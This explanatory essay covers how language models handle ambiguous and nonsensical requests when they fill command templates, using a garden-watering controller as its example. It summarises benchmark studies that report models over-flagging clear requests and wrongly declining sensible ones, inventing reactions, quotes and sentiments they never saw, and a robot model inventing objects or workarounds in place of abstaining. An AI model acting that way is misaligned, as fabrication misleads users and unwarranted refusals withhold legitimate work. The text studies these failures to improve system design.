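The same approach works less well for the beds. Suppose the developer adds a command `soak_wall_beds()`, which waters zones 1 and 4. Anyone who means both beds gets the right result. But if a person calls zone 1 "the herbs" and means only zone 4, the command will probably water the herbs too, every time. The template fixes which zones are watered, even though people can mean different things by the same words.

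A required slot can hide missing information. The request gives no number for the required `minutes` slot, but the model can write 20, and the finished command then looks as if the person had asked for twenty minutes. To expose the gap, the developer has to let the model write `not stated` in the slot, so that the software can prompt the person for a number.

A required slot that accepts `not stated` would help with the length of the soak but not with the beds. "The beds by the wall" seems to supply the missing value, so the model has little reason to write `not stated`. Required slots are therefore better for catching vagueness than semantic ambiguity.

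### How much correctness models lose

For Orchid, Yang and colleagues took 1,304 clearly described Python tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each description four times, once for each type of ambiguity, producing 5,216 ambiguous variants. People spent more than 246 hours individually checking 1,312 of these and revising them where necessary. They did not individually check the other 3,904. Six models released between March 2023 and January 2025 (GPT-4, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-2.5-Coder and CodeLlama-34B) then wrote five programs for each description.

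On average, ambiguity lowered the share of programs that passed the original task's tests by 7.22 percentage points. The largest drop was 32.35 points, for GPT-4 on BigCodeBench tasks with semantic ambiguity. But GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points on BigCodeBench with every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10 there. A drop that large and uniform suggests that something besides ambiguity also went wrong. Without GPT-4, the average loss is about 4 points.

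The tests accept only the original reading, so a model fails if it writes correct code for the other one. The scores therefore measure whether the code matches the intended reading.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) let models ask questions, which Orchid's coding test did not. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming-contest problems and wrote a key question to recover each detail. One problem requires "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, a model could ask one question or write the final code. If its question matched a key question, it received the answer. Otherwise, the reply was that the point wasn't ambiguous.

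Recovering every detail took 1.65 questions per problem on average. The table shows how many questions the models asked and how often their code was correct.

| Model | Questions per problem | Correct, details deleted | Correct, full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
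| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

When details were deleted from the description, the models lost between 7.8 and 19.8 points, even though they could ask questions. Most asked too few. Gemini asked more than enough, but many of its questions missed the deleted details. Extra reasoning helped Claude slightly when the description was complete, but when details were missing, Claude asked even fewer questions with it and wrote correct code less often.

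The models were best at asking about missing units and numerical precision. Three of them asked about two-thirds of the missing units and all of the missing precision rules. No model asked more than 17% of the questions about what belongs in a collection, the kind that "the beds by the wall" raises. Each percentage probably rests on a handful of cases, but the results fit the idea that gaps are easier to notice when they resemble an empty slot.

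Some of the lost points may have little to do with ambiguity. In one of the study's examples, the students deleted the statement that a stack of cards always contains at least one card. The model then wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed. But the description still specified a stack of 100 cards, so it had only one sensible reading. The deletion removed a useful reminder, which made the problem harder but not ambiguous.

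Newer models also ask too few questions when they can choose whether to ask. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an October paper by many of the same researchers, tested four models on the same 419 problems, all with a low reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the key questions, GPT-5-mini 14%, Grok 4.5 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Most of the questions GPT-5.5 did ask were relevant, with 59% matching a key question.

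Models may notice ambiguity more often than they ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on general-knowledge questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. No model requested clarification more than about 5% of the time when given only the question.

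But models also label many clear requests as ambiguous. Each comparison in Orchid had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous descriptions. Claude 3.5 flagged more than 93% of the ambiguous ones, but only about half of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous, so it must have flagged nearly all the clear ones too. If a developer let it ask for clarification whenever it suspected ambiguity, it would question almost every user and annoy those whose requests were clear.

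### Missing details and useful examples

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) studied task descriptions that are ambiguous, don't cover every case, or contradict themselves. These defects lowered the share of correct programs by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the models couldn't reliably tell defective descriptions from clear ones.

Some defects in a task description lower a model's score much more than others. In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on descriptions with vaguer words, one missing requirement, or typing and formatting errors. For example, they removed "in ascending order" from a request to sort the rows of a matrix by their sums. On HumanEval, a missing requirement lowered the scores of both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by 9.7 points. Vaguer words lowered them by about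 7 points, and formatting errors by no more than 3.

On LiveCodeBench, the source of ClarifyCodeBench's contest problems, a missing requirement lowered the same two models' scores by only 4.0 and 1.5 points. Akli and colleagues attribute this to the sample inputs and outputs in those problems, which often reveal the missing rule. ClarifyCodeBench probably shows larger drops because the students tried to delete details that a model couldn't recover from the remaining text, and sometimes deleted a sample too.

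Examples can also help in the garden. If the system keeps a log that the model can read, the request "Give the beds by the wall a good soak, like last Sunday" could settle which beds to water and for how long.

Akli and colleagues also trained a small model, SpecValidator, to detect defects in task descriptions before another model writes any code. It scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed defects and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.56, even with four examples in its prompt. SpecValidator had the advantage of training on the same kinds of artificial defects used in the test. It most often confused clear descriptions with incomplete ones, because nothing in the text shows that a requirement was deleted. It also found real defects in MBPP, where it flagged 33 original descriptions as incomplete and three researchers agreed with it on 24 of them.

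### When a model always picks the same reading

Another way to detect ambiguity is to have a model write several programs for the same request and run them on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, the request may be ambiguous. In Orchid, ambiguity made the programs less consistent. On its HumanEval tasks, 28% of pairs of GPT-4 programs gave different test results when the description was ambiguous, compared with 14% when it was clear.

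Comparing a model's programs doesn't reveal an ambiguity when they all follow the same reading. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, call this "detrimental semantic collapse" when the reading is wrong. For example, one MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number.

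Richter and Papadakis had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs for every task. With the original MBPP descriptions, a model's ten programs all behaved identically and were wrong for 10% to 16% of tasks, depending on the model. With ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of the descriptions, this happened for 23% to 55% of tasks.

Using several models doesn't necessarily help, because they can all misinterpret a request in the same way. In the Ansible example, the file was supposed to be copied within the remote computer, but all six models tested wrote code that copied it from the administrator's computer, possibly because Ansible's copy function does that by default.

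Writing more programs helps only if the model sometimes chooses the other reading. If it does so with probability *p*, the chance that *k* programs all miss that reading is

(1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

Suppose 95% of the model's programs water both wall beds and 5% water only zone 4. A sample of ten programs would then miss the second reading about 60% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that about 300 programs per task are needed to be 95% confident that any other behaviour has a probability below 1%. For the 378 MBPP tasks, this would raise the cost with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about $1.30 to $391. Even then, agreement would show only that the model rarely chooses another reading, which could still be the one the person meant.

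A system that bases its questions on disagreements between programs cannot detect a misunderstanding that all the programs share. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a system with GPT-4.1-mini, using another model to play the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% that GPT-4.1-mini achieved with the original descriptions. In 23% of tasks, the programs were all wrong in the same way from the start, so the system asked nothing. When it did ask, it could ask only about points on which the programs differed. For example, if two programs shared a basic misunderstanding but handled an empty list differently, the system asked about the empty list.

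### Letting the model ask

The garden's grammar can allow questions without allowing free text:

```
COMMAND   →  open_valve(ZONE, MINUTES) | ask(QUESTION)
QUESTION  →  which_beds | how_long
```

The developer writes both questions, so every possible output is still easy to review. Asking a question doesn't open a valve, and a model that would have asked one without the template no longer has to open a valve instead.

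The models in ClarifyCodeBench were allowed to ask questions but seldom did, so permission alone isn't enough. Clear instructions to ask can help a great deal. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each paying at least $4,000. The model received an incomplete request, with instructions to clarify critical details with a simulated client before writing any code. The table shows how many of the 100 projects passed every test.

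| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to incomplete requests. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 projects when asking questions. But the conditions were favourable, because the simulated client was always available and another model checked its answers for accuracy. The scores without questions were low partly because the tests required particular inputs and outputs that no model could reliably guess.

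Questions take people's time, and many turn out to be unnecessary. On ClarifyCodeBench, a method that bases its questions on disagreements between programs asked 37% of the key questions with GPT-5-mini, but about six in seven of the questions it asked didn't match any key question. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the coding agent OpenHands asked at least one question on 32.5% of problems that were already complete, while Claude Code did so on 5%.

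Fang and colleagues designed CONTRA to filter out such questions. It works as follows:

1. The model lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
4. Software runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, for at least one input, most programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.
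5. The model chooses which of the remaining questions to ask, taking account of the answers so far.

This applies the definition of ambiguity directly, because it keeps a question only if the answer changes what the code does. It also largely avoids the problem of a model settling on one reading, because the system specifies which reading the model should program. But the model still has to generate the right question in the first step.

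With GPT-5.5, CONTRA found 37% of the key questions, up from 15%, and half of the questions it asked matched a key question. The share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. CONTRA needs at least six programs to test each question. A variant that tests a question only when the model is about to ask it cut the number of tests by 96% for GPT-5.5, with little loss of quality.

Methods for choosing clarifying questions only help if someone is there to answer. A garden system with an ambiguous instruction for its five o'clock morning watering has to wait for an answer, skip the watering or guess.

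### Showing the command before it runs

The system can instead show the person its interpretation. For the beds by the wall, it might display "Water zone 4 for 20 minutes. Zone 1 will stay dry." A person who wanted both beds watered can correct this at once. A filled template is short and always has the same form, so a person can check it without knowing how to program. Checking a page of Python for the same mistake would be much harder.

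The second sentence of the display is important because somebody who sees only `open_valve(4, 20)` has to remember which bed zone 4 is and notice that zone 1 is missing. Coding agents seldom point out such alternatives. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA that works inside Claude Code and reports the choices the agent made. In a test on 40 small coding tasks, they checked whether the report of each choice explained what the request had left open, what the agent had done, and what it could have done instead. Claude Code's own reports covered all three 2.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% when CONTRA was added.

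In one demonstration, writing the code took 40 seconds and cost $0.47. Reporting and testing the choices added 105 seconds and $0.23. The study measured how complete the reports were, not whether people used them to catch mistakes. The reports appear after the agent has changed the code, which is acceptable when the programmer can undo the change, but the garden system would have to show its report before opening a valve.

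People also stop reading carefully when they have to approve everything. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, most approved a clearly dangerous command. The garden system could reduce this risk by running clear requests such as "Water the tomatoes in zone 2 for ten minutes" immediately and asking for confirmation only when it had to supply a value the user left out.

### Confirming a statement of intent

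When the code is too long for a user to check, the user can confirm a precise description of what it should do instead. Astrogator, the system in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, has a formal language for this that resembles English. In one example, the user asks in ordinary language to move a file, and the formal statement reads:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
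```

The word "remote" appears twice because the statement specifies which computer each path is on. This detail works like a required slot that the user can see. Once the user confirms the statement, a model writes the Ansible program, and software checks whether the program does what the statement describes.

The statement still leaves some choices open. For instance, a program that downloads a project with the tool Git may install Git first or assume it is already installed. Both versions can satisfy the statement, but the second fails on a computer without Git. Astrogator's design therefore includes a second check, in which the user reviews the assumptions the program adds.

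On 21 tasks, the software verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The researchers didn't test whether users notice when a formal statement differs from what they meant. They also left translating ordinary language into formal statements for later work, although they expect language models to be able to do it.

The main drawback is that specialists have to build a new language and a store of background facts for each field. The statement "install numpy" works only because Astrogator's store of facts includes the package's name on each operating system. This effort could be worthwhile in a field such as server administration, where many people need similar programs.

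The garden system doesn't need a separate language, because its commands are already as short as any statement of intent. But the developer can borrow the store of facts. When someone confirms that "the beds by the wall" means zones 1 and 4, the system can save that meaning under the person's name and apply it next time without asking. Someone else in the household who means only zone 4 can have a separate entry.

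## Nonsensical requests and templates with no way to decline

A nonsensical request such as "Water the tomatoes for minus blue minutes" has no right command, unlike an ambiguous request, which has one that the system can't identify. A clarifying question or a stored meaning therefore can't help, and the best a model can do is run no command.

To state this exactly, let *C*(*r*) be the set of available commands, or sequences of commands, that would satisfy a reading *r*. A request is nonsensical if

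*C*(*r*) = ∅ for every plausible reading *r*.

Whether a request can be satisfied depends on the system as well as the words. "Close the greenhouse window" makes sense in a house with a motorized window, but no command in this garden satisfies it. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) traces the fault to the request's premises, meaning all the background information the user supplies. If a premise is false, no code can do what the user wanted.

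*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) divides the instructions that a robot should not carry out into eight categories. Three cover ambiguous instructions, such as "Hand me my favorite drink" when several drinks are in view, and the other five cover instructions for which no action would be right.

| Category | Instruction to a robot | Garden equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Hand over a rubber duck when there is none | Water the roses, when nobody has planted any |
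| Physical impossibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | Soak all four beds within one second |
| Missing capability | Report whether an orange smells bad | Shade the lettuces |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | Water the tomatoes but keep their soil dry |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | Stop the water in zone 2, when the valve is closed |

"Minus blue minutes" is closest to a contradiction, though its words don't so much conflict as fail to fit together.

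People often ask robots questions that the robots can't answer. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched videos of rooms and wrote questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked context the robot would need, including ambiguous questions as well as unanswerable ones.

### When every answer opens a valve

All 120 garden commands open a valve, so any finished output from the enforced template opens one, whatever the request was. Better training or a better prompt can change only which valve opens and for how long. A well-trained model might output `open_valve(2, 1)` because one minute does the least damage, but this would still open a valve that nobody asked to open.

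Suppose the developer adds a 121st command, `decline()`, which opens nothing and tells the person that the system can't carry out the request. The probability that a valve opens is now

1 − *P*(`decline()`).

The template now allows the right answer, but how often it occurs depends on the model. If a model would begin with "Sorry", blocking that word divides its probability between `open` and `decline` in proportion to what each already had, just as blocking turned a question into a command. If the prompt never mentions `decline()`, the model may give it almost no probability.

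### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how the presence of a decline option changes a model's answers. Each model saw a social media post with its engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. It then had to describe how people had reacted. The post and the question stayed the same in three formats:

- In prose, the model wrote two to four sentences and could simply explain that it had no replies to read.
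- In a schema with a decline option, it could enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty.
- In a schema without one, it had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name some themes and supply a representative quote.

Usman counted any concrete claim about people's reactions as an invention. The table shows how often each model's output contained an invention, usually across 40 trials per format.

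| Model | Prose | Schema with decline option | Schema without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Opus and Haiku have low figures in the last column because they usually broke the format instead of filling it in.

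GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that a format can cause a model to make things up. In prose, it almost always acknowledged that it had no replies to judge from, but when the schema required an answer, it described them in all 40 trials. That difference is too large to be explained by chance. Usman's broader claim, that the form itself causes models to invent things, fits the other models less well. Most of them, including Sonnet, already invented reactions in prose, so the schema could not increase invention much.

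Some of the "inventions" are also debatable, because 12,400 likes are some evidence, though weak, that people approved of a post. A quote from a reply that the model never saw is harder to defend.

A second set of inputs avoids that problem. Usman gave the four commercial models 20 customer-support tickets with details such as the call's length and priority, but no transcript of the call. GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it answered in prose or had a decline option, but it invented something in every trial without a decline option. The three Claude models invented nothing in any format. With a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models weren't simply refusing every request. Sonnet's result in the strictest format fell from 90% on the first set to 0% on this one, so a developer can't assume a model will behave the same way on a new task.

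The tickets also show that closed slots are more dangerous than free-text ones. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials, often reporting frustration based on a high priority and several earlier contacts. In the free-text field for a quote, it never made one up and instead wrote that none was available. A model can't express doubt in a closed slot, so it has no way to object to "blue" in the garden's `minutes` slot.

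Telling the model not to guess may not help if the format requires a guess. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction against inferring sentiment cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. When the schema had no option to decline, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. It worked completely for Phi-4, which left every field empty. These results come from only ten trials per model.

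*PhantomFill* is by one independent researcher and tests how models extract information from text, not how they write commands. Usman reached the commercial models through coding tools that may add hidden instructions, and used a language model to score the prose answers. The 100% for GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on that model's scoring, because software could check the schema's fields directly.

### An option that models can reach but don't use

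In those trials the prompt asked for the schema, but decoding did not enforce it. Usman also ran five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with constrained decoding, which made it impossible to refuse in prose. Without a decline option, they invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials. When the grammar allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in each field, they did so in 100%.

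Across 203 trials, the models never used the "insufficient evidence" option for sentiment, themes or the representative quote. They used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical output, a model reported a positive sentiment, listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written, and then entered "insufficient evidence" for controversy.

Usman concludes that the models noticed the option but avoided it when using it would have meant giving no answer. The results can be explained without that motive. The same five models had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so they would probably have treated the question as answerable in any format. The test does show that making a decline option available is not enough. Usman ran it only on open-weight models, so it doesn't show what GPT-5.5 or Opus would do under enforcement.

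### Refusing by breaking the format

When the schema had no decline option, Haiku wrote an explanation in prose in all 40 trials with social media posts, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. These explanations were honest, but the software receiving them required JSON and couldn't read them. Usman calls this the "refusal tax". Only GPT-5.5, when its schema included a decline option, both avoided inventing anything and always kept to the format.

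In the garden, when the model refuses in prose, the controller rejects the text because it can't read it, and no valve opens, which is the right immediate result. But the software can't tell a deliberate refusal from a malfunction. The person sees an error message instead of the reason, and a program that runs several waterings overnight may stop at the first one.

Automatic retries make this worse. Software like Verma's, which returns an error message after each invalid output and retries, would treat the refusal as a formatting mistake. Opus invented an answer in 13% of trials. Over four independent attempts, the chance of an invented answer would rise to about 43%. The error messages could push it higher, since they prompt the model again for the output it refused to produce.

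On the support tickets, Opus partly solved the problem by returning valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. This broke the required schema, but a developer could easily write software to recognize it. Constrained decoding would have blocked both this answer and the prose refusals, so Opus could only have returned a completed form.

### Choosing no tool

A tool-calling system faces the same choice each time it decides whether any of its tools suits a request. Lee, whose study of tool calls separated the effect of blocking tokens from that of stopping early, tested this choice with three small Qwen3 models. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with ten tools that included a suitable one and once with ten that didn't. The right answer in the second case was `None`. There were three conditions, all with the same prompt:

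1. The model wrote freely, with up to 256 tokens.
2. The model wrote freely, but the software stopped it at the end of the first line.
3. The software also enforced a grammar that allowed only the ten tool names and `None`.

The table compares the first condition with the third, in English and Korean.

| Model and language | Correctly declined, free | Correctly declined, grammar | Correct tool, free | Correct tool, grammar |
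|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

With the grammar, the rate of correct declining fell by as much as 29.5 points, although `None` was always allowed. The drop was statistically clear in four of the six rows, and no row showed a clear gain. The prompts for these requests included two worked examples that ended in `None`, which should have encouraged the models to decline.

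The models chose the right tool more often in every row. Averaged over both kinds of request, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would think the grammar had helped and not see that the models had become worse at declining. The largest gains, for the 4B model, came mostly from stopping at the first line. In English, stopping added 53.7 points and the grammar only 5.9. One likely reason is that Lee marked any answer that named two tools as wrong, and longer answers have more room to name a second one.

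Lee calls the grammar's benefit "repair, not improvement". Compared with just stopping at the first line, the grammar turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. In 545 of these cases, the original output contained no readable answer. The grammar forced the model to write a readable answer, which was sometimes `None`. Better judgment would instead have produced refusals where the model had originally made a clear choice of tool. The other 153 original answers were readable, so repair accounts for most of the gain but perhaps not all of it. Lee also acknowledges that the overall pattern across models fits a simpler explanation, that the grammar helps most where there are the most errors to fix.

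These are very small models, and Lee ran them without the chat format they were trained for, which made unreadable answers more common. Larger models may lose less, but developers need a grammar most when they use small models.

### Rejecting nonsense in prose

A model can use a decline option well only if it recognizes that a request makes no sense. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests this in prose. According to its repository, *BullshitBench v2*, the benchmark has 100 questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics that combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense.

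The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the second half of 2025, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time. By early 2026, models differed widely. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly pushed back on 91% of questions, Qwen 3.5 on 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on 48%, and GPT-4o-mini on 2%. In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. The companies have since released newer models, so these figures don't show which model is best now.

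The main criticism of the benchmark is that it rewards a style of refusal as well as the ability to spot nonsense. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* gives the example of a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of a company resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that this isn't a standard legal term, then invented a way to score it, and all three judges gave it the lowest grade. A search of 3,242 answers with that grade found that about 6% explicitly identified the nonsense. The critique also found that longer answers tended to score worse, which may partly explain why several models did worse with more reasoning.

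The criticism changes the ranking very little. Moving that 6% up to the middle grade would raise no company's average by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2. The benchmark's strict standard is also more relevant to templates. If a model finds "blue minutes" odd but waters the tomatoes anyway, the valve still opens, and the template has no place for the model to comment on the problem.

Sonnet 4.6 did better than GPT-5.5 on BullshitBench but worse on *PhantomFill*. Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91% of BullshitBench's nonsensical questions, but on *PhantomFill* it invented people's reactions in 98% of its prose answers. GPT-5.5 invented them in 2%, but its chat version clearly rejected only about a third of the nonsensical questions. The two benchmarks tested different versions and settings of GPT-5.5, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a model's high score for rejecting one kind of impossible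 question is weak evidence that it will reject another kind.

### Impossible instructions for robots and programmers

Tests with robots are closer to the garden because the output is an action. Yeke and colleagues gave six models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, each paired with a photograph of the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, at 39.0%, while a Gemini model built for robotics abstained 16.5% of the time. Overall, the six models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. The models were therefore better at noticing a missing object than an ambiguous description, though they were poor at both.

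In 430 responses where GPT-5.4 should have abstained, it invented an object to act on. In another 188, it replaced a sense the robot lacked with a physical test, such as squeezing an object. More reasoning made it abstain less, perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to find a workaround.

The original prompt didn't present abstaining as an option. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy that allowed it, abstention on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for the robotics model and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding examples brought the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. Much of the original failure therefore came from the prompt. But all of these instructions called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how many sensible instructions the new prompt would have blocked.

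Prompting doesn't always help so much. Wu and colleagues found that it brought only marginal gains when robots had to answer questions about rooms. In their test, the best model recognized 42.79% of the questions it should not answer, compared with 91.17% for people. Some of these questions made a false assumption, such as asking what a teddy bear is made of when there is no teddy bear. The best model recognized 39.71% of those, compared with 94.19% for people.

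A robot can also give up too soon. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent simulated robots to find objects, half of which weren't in the room named in the instruction. Earlier robots had no way to report this, so *VLN-NF* added a `NOT-FOUND` action. Robots that learned to use it by imitating example searches tended to declare an object missing before they had looked properly. The best system scored 6.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines reaching the room, searching it and making the right decision. Absence is harder to establish than presence because the robot has to search the whole room rather than spot the object once.

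Programmers also ask for impossible things, such as an algorithm that mathematics rules out or code that uses a package nobody has written. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested models on 270 such requests and 91 similar but solvable ones. On impossible algorithms and conflicting requirements, models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote baseless code 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. Size didn't help with packages that don't exist. A model can't deduce which packages people have published the way it can deduce that two requirements conflict.

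### Building a way to decline

A single `decline()` command at the start can come too late. Once the model has written `open_valve(2, `, the grammar allows only the numbers from 1 to 30, even if the model reaches "blue" in the request and recognizes the problem there. The developer can avoid this by adding a way out to every slot, much like the `not stated` value for a missing number of minutes:

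```
COMMAND  →  open_valve(ZONE, MINUTES) | decline(REASON)
ZONE     →  1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | none
MINUTES  →  1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 30 | none
REASON   →  no_such_bed | not_a_time | cannot_do_that
```

The software opens a valve only if both slots contain a number. This grammar has 158 possible outputs, of which 120 open a valve and 38 do nothing. The listed reasons let the software explain the refusal without a free-text slot.

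Smart-home researchers already give models a simple way to decline. In *HomeBench* (2025), a model turns requests into commands for household devices and must output `error_input` for an invalid request. A prompt printed in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) lists every device with its current state and permitted values, and tells the model to return `error_input` for devices or attributes that don't exist. The model needs this list to detect a request for a missing device, such as a bedroom fan.

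Ordinary software can make some of these checks before the model fills the template. Dasu and colleagues recommend looking up package names in the public registries where programmers publish them. In the garden example, the software can check a list of what grows in each bed. If the model copies the word "roses" from the request and roses aren't on the list, the software can stop there instead of receiving a zone number that looks like any other. The software should use the copied word only for the lookup, never in a command.

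No list covers every nonsensical phrase, so the developer can also have a model first answer in prose whether the system can carry out the request, and use the template only if the answer is yes. GPT-5.5's results suggest that this could work well for some models, since it was honest in prose but couldn't be in the strictest schema. The extra step would have done little for Sonnet on the same posts, because Sonnet invented reactions in prose too. Usman didn't test this two-step design.

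The developer therefore has to measure how the chosen model behaves with the actual template, on both nonsensical and sensible requests. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 garden requests are nonsensical, and the model declines 90% of those but also 5% of the sensible ones. It correctly declines 18 requests and wrongly declines 49, so most of its refusals are mistakes. A wrong refusal does little harm when the person can rephrase the request, but one that cancels the morning watering during a hot week could leave the tomatoes dry.

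A small test can't show that a model is reliable. GPT-5.5 used the decline option in all 40 trials with social media posts, but that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 9%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials, as it does for rare readings of an ambiguous request, and the developer has to repeat them after changing the model, the prompt or the template.
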